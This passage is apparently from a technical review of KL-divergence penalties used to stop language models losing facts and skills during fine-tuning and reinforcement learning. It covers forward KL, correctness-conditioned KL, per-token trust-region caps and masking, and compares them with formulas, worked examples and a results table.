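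No question set can cover every fact. A random sample supports an estimate only for the list it was drawn from, and a model that keeps facts about football clubs might still lose facts about medicines. Developers also have to keep test questions out of training, because training on them can raise the score without protecting other facts.

### Forward KL on factual text

A penalty can use the same kind of fixed text as a measurement. If $F$ is a set of factual positions in stored passages, the training loss becomes

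$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t \in F}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Like a measurement on fixed text, this penalty covers dates that the model would no longer write by itself. It adds a pass over the passages during training and requires storing the reference model's predictions.

The closest test is the self-distillation experiment by Kaplan and colleagues. Its KL term also protected similar facts outside the training text, so a penalty may protect facts that aren't explicitly included in it. The researchers didn't group the facts by frequency.

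Other methods choose where to apply a penalty, but for different purposes. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) computes KL only over vocabulary items that matter for safety and gives the most important ones more weight. A version for facts could use names or years instead. But if it rescaled the probabilities within a set of years to sum to one, it wouldn't penalize a model that stopped giving years altogether.

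Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, find the training tokens where the model is most uncertain or has drifted furthest from the reference. They replace the SFT loss on these tokens with a reverse KL penalty. On four mathematics competitions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 68.4% of problems within 32 attempts, compared with 63.3% after ordinary SFT. Single-attempt accuracy was nearly the same, at 41.7% compared with 41.0% after ordinary SFT. The method applies the penalty only to tokens in the training examples, so it doesn't cover the club's founding year if no example mentions it.

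Dang and colleagues used a different kind of KL penalty to keep the model's attention to key names close to its earlier level while it learned unfamiliar facts. This substantially reduced errors on questions of the same type as the new facts and on one set of real-world questions. Accuracy fell modestly on some other questions. The researchers think the penalty prevented an increase in attention to names that ordinary training would have produced on those questions. They didn't report results by how common the facts were.

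### Correctness-conditioned KL

To avoid preserving the reference model's wrong answers, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes a penalty called CoKL that compares only correct responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoKL}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q^{+}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p^{+}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $q^+$ and $p^+$ are the two models' probabilities for correct responses, rescaled to sum to one. Before training, the reference model answers a set of prompts and an automatic checker keeps the correct responses. Training then raises the probability of these stored responses and lowers the probability of correct responses that the current model writes. The two effects cancel when $q^+$ and $p^+$ match.

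The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, first on mathematics and then on chat. In the table, the first number is how much mathematical ability the model kept. A score of 100 means it lost none during chat training, and 0 means it lost as much as a model trained without a penalty. The second number is the improvement in chat, where 100 matches the improvement from training without a penalty.

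| Penalty | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68; 85 | 26; 102 | −340; 78 |
| Forward KL | 71; 93 | 73; 98 | 45; 102 |
| Forward KL from correct stored responses | 74; 95 | 73; 98 | 43; 104 |
| CoKL | 72; 101 | 75; 101 | 46; 104 |

CoKL had the best overall score for each model, but ordinary forward KL preserved mathematics nearly as well. The −340 means the model lost over four times as much with reverse KL as without a penalty. That ratio may exaggerate the harm if the loss without a penalty was small.

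The 1.7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score fell from 75 to 4 when the researchers removed the stored responses from the CoKL loss.

The researchers didn't test CoKL on long-tail facts, and its formula gives little reason to expect it to protect them. If a question has only one correct response, such as "1911", both $q^+$ and $p^+$ give it a probability of 1, so the penalty is zero whether the model's actual probability of answering "1911" is 0.90 or 0.05. If several wordings are correct, CoKL preserves their relative probabilities but still allows their total probability to fall.

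The training program gives some protection. When none of the current model's sampled responses is correct, it only raises the probability of the stored responses. With eight samples per prompt, all eight are wrong 66% of the time if the right answer has a probability of 0.05, but 0.4% of the time if it has a probability of 0.50. The program would therefore mostly restore facts after the model had nearly lost them.

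Forward KL from correct stored responses, the third method in the table, works better for facts with a single right answer. For these facts, it reduces to the negative log-probability of the right answer, which is the ordinary SFT loss. This loss is 0.11 nats when the answer's probability is 0.90 and 3.00 nats when it is 0.05.

### Limits on the largest divergence

Several recent methods limit divergence at individual tokens during reinforcement learning. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) caps the reverse KL between the updated model and the previous one at each token. When a prediction exceeds the cap, *TROLL* replaces it in the training objective with the closest distribution within the cap, and an extra loss term pulls the model towards that distribution. To save computation, it keeps only the most likely tokens, since 5 to 10 of them usually hold more than 99.99% of the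 probability. *TROLL* improved accuracy over the standard method of limiting updates by roughly 3 to 10 points in mathematics and 7 to 18 points in programming.

Small updates can still add up. With a cap of 0.05 nats on each update, the founding year's probability could fall from 0.90 to 0.05 in seven updates. If the cap instead applied to the divergence from the frozen reference model, the probability couldn't fall below about 0.79. But even that cap wouldn't protect an unlikely right answer, because removing the answer adds so little reverse KL.

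The masking method of Li and colleagues discards long responses more often than short ones because they are more likely to contain a token above the threshold. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the method discards 39% of 500-token responses and 99% of 5,000-token ones.

Some of these large divergences come from rounding. In models that send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks are used. Li and colleagues give an example in which the same token has a probability of 0.9 in the program that generates responses and 0.001 in the program that trains the model.

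Training on mathematics was stable with a maximum of 0.05 nats per token. A looser maximum of 0.1 and an average limit of 0.002 each failed alone but worked together. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives guarantees from both the maximum and the average, and prefers the average for long responses because it gives a tighter bound on the error in predicted reward.

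These methods aim to make training stable, and their tests don't measure long-tail facts.

### Preserving the reference model's errors

A strict forward KL penalty can block corrections, just as a strict reverse KL penalty can. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the CoKL paper shows that the best probability of a right answer under a forward KL penalty is

$$\frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta Z}}{2}$$

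where $Z$ is the reference model's probability of a right answer. If $Z$ is 0.01, the result is 98% at β = 0.02 but only 10% at β = 1. Under reverse KL at β = 1, it is 2.7%.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* tries to avoid this problem by having the reference model make small corrections to the current model's output. The constraint on the current model relaxes when its output improves and tightens when its output gets worse. In dialogue and programming, models trained this way received higher rewards even though they moved far from the reference model. For facts, this method would help only if the reference model could identify the right answer.

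A one-sided penalty would discourage a model from losing correct answers without blocking corrections. The CoKL paper tested one that took effect when the share of correct responses in a batch fell below the reference model's. It didn't consistently preserve more mathematical ability, and it reduced the improvement in chat for all three models. Because the penalty used the batch average, a newly corrected answer could also offset a lost one. Applying it to each fact separately would prevent that, but the developer would need a verified answer for every fact. The developer could add those answers to the training data instead.
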